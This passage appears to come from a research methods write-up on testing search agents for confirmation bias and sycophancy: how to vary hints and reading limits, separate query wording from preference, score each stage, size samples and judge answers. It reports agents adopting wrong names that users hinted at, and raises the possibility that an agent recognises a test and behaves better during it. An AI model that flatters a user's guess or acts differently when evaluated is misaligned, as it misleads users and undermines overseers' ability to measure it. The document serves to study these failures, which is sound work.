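*Selective exposure to information* (Fischer, Jonas and colleagues, 2005) found that limiting how much people could read increased their preference for supporting information, and that a mere cue that information was scarce also did so. Hart and colleagues list effect sizes of d = 0.66 for people given neither a limit nor a cue and d = 1.77 for people given only the cue. A test for agents should therefore vary the limit and the cue separately. The software would let the agent open either three documents or twelve, and the instructions would either mention scarcity or not. Searches should not count towards the limit. They did in Xiao and Yu's tests, which left an agent that tried a second query with less of its limit for reading.

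Fischer and colleagues explain the effect by proposing that people expect supporting information to be better, and that a limit makes them rely on that expectation more. Their third experiment suggests that relying on it takes some thought, since a limit produced a d of 2.22 in ordinary conditions but −0.34 under mental load. Researchers could check whether the explanation applies to agents by having the agents rate the six titles for likely quality in separate runs. If a hint doesn't raise the ratings of documents that agree with it, but a tight limit still makes the agent more one-sided, the explanation doesn't apply.

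Testing every combination would take too many runs, so changing one thing at a time is better. The table lists the number of runs for each world.

| What changes | Runs per world |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the control run, twice | 2 |
| The hint: right or wrong, from the user, the agent or a third party | 6 |
| The goal: argue for either candidate, with no hint | 2 |
| The limit: three new combinations of limit and message, each with no hint and with a wrong hint from the user | 6 |
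| The search engine: free searching with a keyword or a meaning-based engine, each with no hint and with a wrong hint | 4 |
| No search: all the documents supplied in full, with no hint and with a wrong hint | 2 |

With 200 worlds, this comes to 4,400 runs per model. Xiao and Yu made 41,400 runs with ten models, so the cost is realistic.

### Separating preference from repeated words

The test includes runs with free searching because a fixed first page can't show whether the agent's queries would have found both sides. But these runs can mislead when the search engine matches keywords. Suppose the engine gives a document one point for each word it shares with the query. For "Tannerholt Meridian Tables author", every document about the tables gets three points, whichever candidate it supports. For "Maren Corvane Tannerholt Meridian Tables", documents that name Corvane get five points and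 the others still get three. The three documents supporting Corvane then fill the page, even if the agent was only checking the guess.

A meaning-based engine would weaken this effect but not remove it, since a document about Corvane is still closer in meaning to a query about Corvane. Another option is to replace both candidates' names with "the author" in the searchable text and show the names only on the results page. Typing "Corvane" would then not raise the ranking of documents about Corvane, so any remaining shortage of counter-evidence must come from the rest of the query's wording or from searching less.

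Researchers can also measure the effect of the name without running the model again. The agent writes its first query before it has seen any results, so they can delete the hinted name from the logged query and run it through the same search engine. Suppose the first query surfaces counter-evidence in 150 of 200 worlds without a hint and in 60 with one, and deleting the name raises that to 140. The name then accounts for 80 of the 90 worlds in the drop. This doesn't explain why the agent typed the name, but its later queries are more informative, because an agent that is only checking a guess should also try a search without the name.

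### Scoring each stage

Jhaveri and colleagues distinguish bias in how a model selects evidence from bias in how it interprets evidence. A search log lets researchers draw finer distinctions. To measure bias in queries, Xiao and Yu count a results page as leaning towards a candidate if it has more documents for that candidate than for the other. They average the pages within each run before averaging across runs, so a run with ten searches counts no more than a run with one.

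The best measure of opening to compare with the human experiments is which document the agent opens first from the fixed page. Researchers should also count how many documents it opens on each side. To measure stopping, they can compare how often the agent ends its search right after a document that supports the hint with how often it does so right after one that opposes it.

How the agent weighs evidence is the hardest stage to score. Luna opened counter-evidence in only 41 of the 200 runs with a wrong hint, and the worlds in those 41 runs may have been unusually easy. Its error rate in them therefore can't be compared fairly with its error rate in the 151 control runs where it opened counter-evidence. The runs without search solve this problem because the agent receives every document whether or not it has a hint.

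The test should grade each answer as right, wrong or declined to choose. An agent that declines more often after a hint is behaving differently from one that adopts the wrong name, even if their accuracy falls by the same amount.

Researchers should report results for every stage, even if they also give each model a label. Xiao and Yu label a model by the first stage at which the hint caused a detectable drop of at least 20 points. The labels were the same at every threshold they tried from 10 to 30 points. But their rule labels MiniMax for errors after opening, even though the hint also lowered its rate of opening counter-evidence by 7 points.

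### How many choices the test needs

The human average of d = 0.36 corresponds to odds of 1.92, so about 66 per cent of choices would be agreeable. To detect a share p that differs from 50 per cent, the usual formula for the number of choices is

n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real bias (80 per cent power). For p = 0.6575, the test needs about 77 choices. If the true bias were half as large (d = 0.18, or 58 per cent), it would need about 300.

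The formula assumes the choices are independent, but an agent that opens one Corvane document may be more likely to open another. If each run contains m choices with a correlation of r between them, the required number of choices is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r. With four openings per run and a correlation of 0.3, the 77 choices become about 146. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for analysing evaluations, reports that standard errors can more than triple once the analysis accounts for repeated samples of the same item, and offsetting a threefold increase takes nine times as much data.

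Using only the first opening in each world avoids the problem. With 200 worlds, the test has 80 per cent power to detect a share of about 60 per cent, or a d of 0.22, so it could find a bias noticeably smaller than the human average.

### Comparing paired runs

The effect of a hint is the difference between two runs in the same world, one with the hint and one without. Suppose that in 30 of 200 worlds the agent opens counter-evidence only without the hint, and in 10 only with it. In the other 160, the hint makes no difference. Overall, the hint has then reduced the share of worlds in which the agent opens counter-evidence by (30 − 10) / 200, or 10 percentage points.

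McNemar's test looks only at the 40 worlds that changed. If the hint had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like 40 tosses of a fair coin. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 has a probability of 0.0022, so chance is a poor explanation. For the margin of error, let b and c be the numbers of changes in each direction and N the number of worlds:

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / N) / N = √38 / 200 ≈ 3.1 points

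The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 10, from 4.0 to 16.0 points. Xiao and Yu use a more careful interval devised by Robert Newcombe, which also depends on how often the agent opens counter-evidence overall. If it did so in 140 worlds without the hint and 120 with it, Newcombe's interval would be 3.9 to 16.0. Treating the same runs as two unrelated groups would give a much wider interval of 0.7 to 19.3. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends taking differences question by question for this reason.

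The number of worlds needed depends on the difference D and on the share of worlds that change, C:

N = [1.96√C + 0.84√(C − D²)]² / D²

If 20 per cent of worlds change, detecting a 10-point difference with 80 per cent power takes about 155 worlds, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 630. Two hundred worlds are therefore enough to detect effects like those on Luna and Sol, but not a 5-point difference.

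Testing many models also raises the risk that one of them crosses the threshold by luck. Xiao and Yu use Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest probability by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on until a result is not below 0.05. If 0.0022 were the smallest of nine results, it would become 0.020 and pass. They also require the 95 per cent interval to exclude zero. The result for Qwen3-Next shows why both rules help. When the dead-end searches were someone else's, the model changed strategy 8 points less often, and the interval (−15.6 to −0.3) just excluded zero. But McNemar's test gave a probability of 0.056 even before the correction, so Xiao and Yu did not count the difference as an effect.

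### When the test finds nothing

Failing to detect an effect doesn't show that the agent is unbiased. To claim that, researchers have to say in advance how small an effect they would ignore, and then show that the true effect is probably smaller. Xiao and Yu set this margin at 5 points in either direction and require the whole 90 per cent interval to fall inside it. (A 90 per cent interval leaves a 5 per cent risk at each end, which matches the usual threshold.)

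This standard is hard to meet when an agent's results vary a lot. If 20 worlds change in each direction, the estimated effect is zero, but the 90 per cent interval runs from −5.2 to 5.2 points, so the researchers can't claim that the hint has no meaningful effect. With an agent this variable, they need more than 200 worlds. Of the three models that wrong hints did not detectably harm, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5 met the standard. Sonnet 5 narrowly missed it, only because its interval extended to a 5.05-point improvement in accuracy from a wrong hint.

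Missing runs can also hide or create an effect. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, score a timeout or crash as a wrong answer, which makes sense for measuring how well an agent serves its users. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) leaves incomplete runs out. Either choice can mislead if one condition has more failures. Fable 5 failed to answer in 32 more runs with no hint than with a wrong hint, so scoring the failures as errors would have made the wrong hint look up to 16 points more helpful than it was.

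A safer method is to calculate the effect twice, first giving every missing run the result that makes the hint look most harmful, then the result that makes it look least harmful. For Haiku 4.5, which had three missing runs, Xiao and Yu found that the loss of accuracy must lie between 14.5 and 16.0 points. For Fable 5, the effect could be anything from a 17-point loss to a 30-point gain.

### Checking the grades

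A language model usually has to grade the answers, since an answer can mention both candidates before choosing one. Xiao and Yu tested seven possible judges on 330 answers whose correct grades they knew. Six judges made no mistakes, and the seventh graded 97 per cent correctly. A simple program that matched names graded only 63 per cent correctly, because it could not recognise an answer that declined to choose. In the experiments, the judge always came from a different model family than the agent, and a second judge settled doubtful cases.

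Grading errors occurred even with good judges. Some judges had received only the first 2,000 characters of long answers, and regrading the 342 affected answers changed 35 grades. The researchers also counted an agent as following the hint if its answer was wrong and contained the hinted name. This rule can count answers that mention the name only to reject it. The researchers found some false cases in a separate check of the rule, and removing them lowered Opus 5's order effect from 26 to 23 points.

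Kaplan points out that a judge's biases cancel out in a comparison if they are the same on both sides. They may differ in a test of hints, because answers written after a hint probably mention the hinted name more often. The judge should therefore see the answer but not the hint, and researchers should check some answers from each condition by hand.

### How far early chance events spread

Two runs of the same agent on the same question can differ greatly. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software problems. Over ten repeats of the whole set, each agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always choose its most likely next word, did not remove the variation. In one case, an agent's reasoning in two runs at temperature zero was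 identical until it planned to "search for" a piece of code in the first and to "check" the source in the second. This led to different first commands, and only the second run solved the problem.

Researchers should also hesitate to lower the temperature just to get more consistent results. One of the coding agents solved 31.4 per cent of problems at its usual temperature and 20.4 per cent at zero, so a test at zero would have measured a worse agent than the one people use.

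Research agents also give different answers from run to run. Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*, made an agent more random at one step and kept the other steps as predictable as possible. At the higher of the two temperatures they used, two runs gave different answers 55 per cent of the time on average when the randomness was at the first step, and 35 per cent when it was at the third. The findings in the agent's reports also varied more than the sources it cited, so runs that read much the same pages can still reach different conclusions.

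Chance has the most influence at the start of a run, which is also when the hint arrives. A log in which an agent receives a hint and goes wrong is therefore weak evidence that the hint was responsible, because the same agent might have gone wrong anyway. The null test measures how often runs differ by chance. If two control runs differ in whether the agent opens counter-evidence in 40 of 200 worlds, a similar number of changes after a hint would suggest an effect only if most of them went in the same direction.

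Extra runs are usually best spent on new worlds. With n worlds and T runs in each, Mustahsan and colleagues give the variance of an average score as

variance = (variance between worlds) / n + (variance between runs) / (n × T)

For a fixed total of n × T runs, the second term stays the same and the first shrinks as n grows. If the variance between worlds is five times the variance between runs, running 400 worlds once each gives a standard error 47 per cent smaller than running 100 worlds four times each. Pairing removes much of the variation between worlds, but the hint's effect can still differ from one world to another, so adding worlds is still better than repeating runs in the same ones.

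### Invented worlds and real questions

Xiao and Yu used very short documents about invented worlds, which their agents had no prior knowledge of. Real pages are longer, come from publishers the agent may treat as reliable or unreliable, and often cover familiar subjects. Their results show how a hint can affect an agent, but they don't measure how often agents mislead people in ordinary use.

A second, smaller set of real questions would help, especially because the agent can have its own beliefs about them. Researchers would ask each question ten times without tools and treat an answer as a belief if the agent gives it, say, eight times. This also identifies the questions on which the agent already knows the right answer and can score perfectly while ignoring everything it reads.

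Researchers can't assign a model's beliefs at random, so a preference for documents that agree with those beliefs might just be a preference for better documents. Using models that disagree helps to separate these explanations. If one model believes a claim and another rejects it, the same document agrees with one and challenges the other. If the bias is real, then over many such questions, each model should open a document more often when the document agrees with that model's belief.

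The pages must not change between runs. Zhai and colleagues used a search service designed to return the same results for the same query, and finished their experiment within 50 hours. A saved copy of the pages would be better, because other researchers could repeat the test later.

Researchers also need to run each real question more times, because they can't generate as many real questions as they like. Mustahsan and colleagues measured the share of the variation in an agent's results that came from differences between questions rather than luck. On the hardest level of GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, the share was 0.30 for GPT-4o with search and 0.63 for GPT-5 with search. If the share is r, an average over 4(1 − r)/r runs has a reliability of 0.8. Researchers would therefore need about ten runs per question for GPT-4o and three for GPT-5 to say with some confidence which questions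 cause trouble.

The agent's reasoning setting could make any of these results misleading. Kaplan fine-tuned a small Qwen model on medical advice. With reasoning switched on, the model behaved normally even when three-quarters of that advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Reasoning could hide a search bias in the same way, so the test should cover both settings. The results could also be misleading because an agent may recognise a test and behave better during it. Behaviour changed as much on Kaplan's most test-like questions as on the rest, which is reassuring but doesn't rule this out.

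### Wrong conclusions and how to prevent them

| Tempting conclusion | What may have happened instead | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The agent avoids opposing documents | The engine never returned any | A first page with three documents for each side |
| A query naming the suspected answer is biased | The agent was checking the guess | Look for later queries without the name |
| The agent prefers documents that agree with it | It prefers the top result, a certain name or a certain publisher | Random order, swapped names and swapped sources |
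| The hint changed the search | The request to check changed it, or chance did | A control with the same request, run twice |
| The agent is sycophantic | It follows any suggestion in its context | The same words from a third party |
| The agent is defending its own belief | It had no belief, or it was arguing an assigned side | Questions without tools, and separate runs for each goal |
| The agent reads counter-evidence and ignores it | It opened counter-evidence only in unusual runs | Runs with every document supplied |
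| The agent is unbiased | The test was too small or couldn't detect bias | A margin set in advance, and the arguing task |
| The search was fair because the answer was right | The agent remembered the answer or was lucky | Questions without tools, and a score for every stage |
| The hint improved accuracy | More of the control runs failed | The best and worst case for missing runs |
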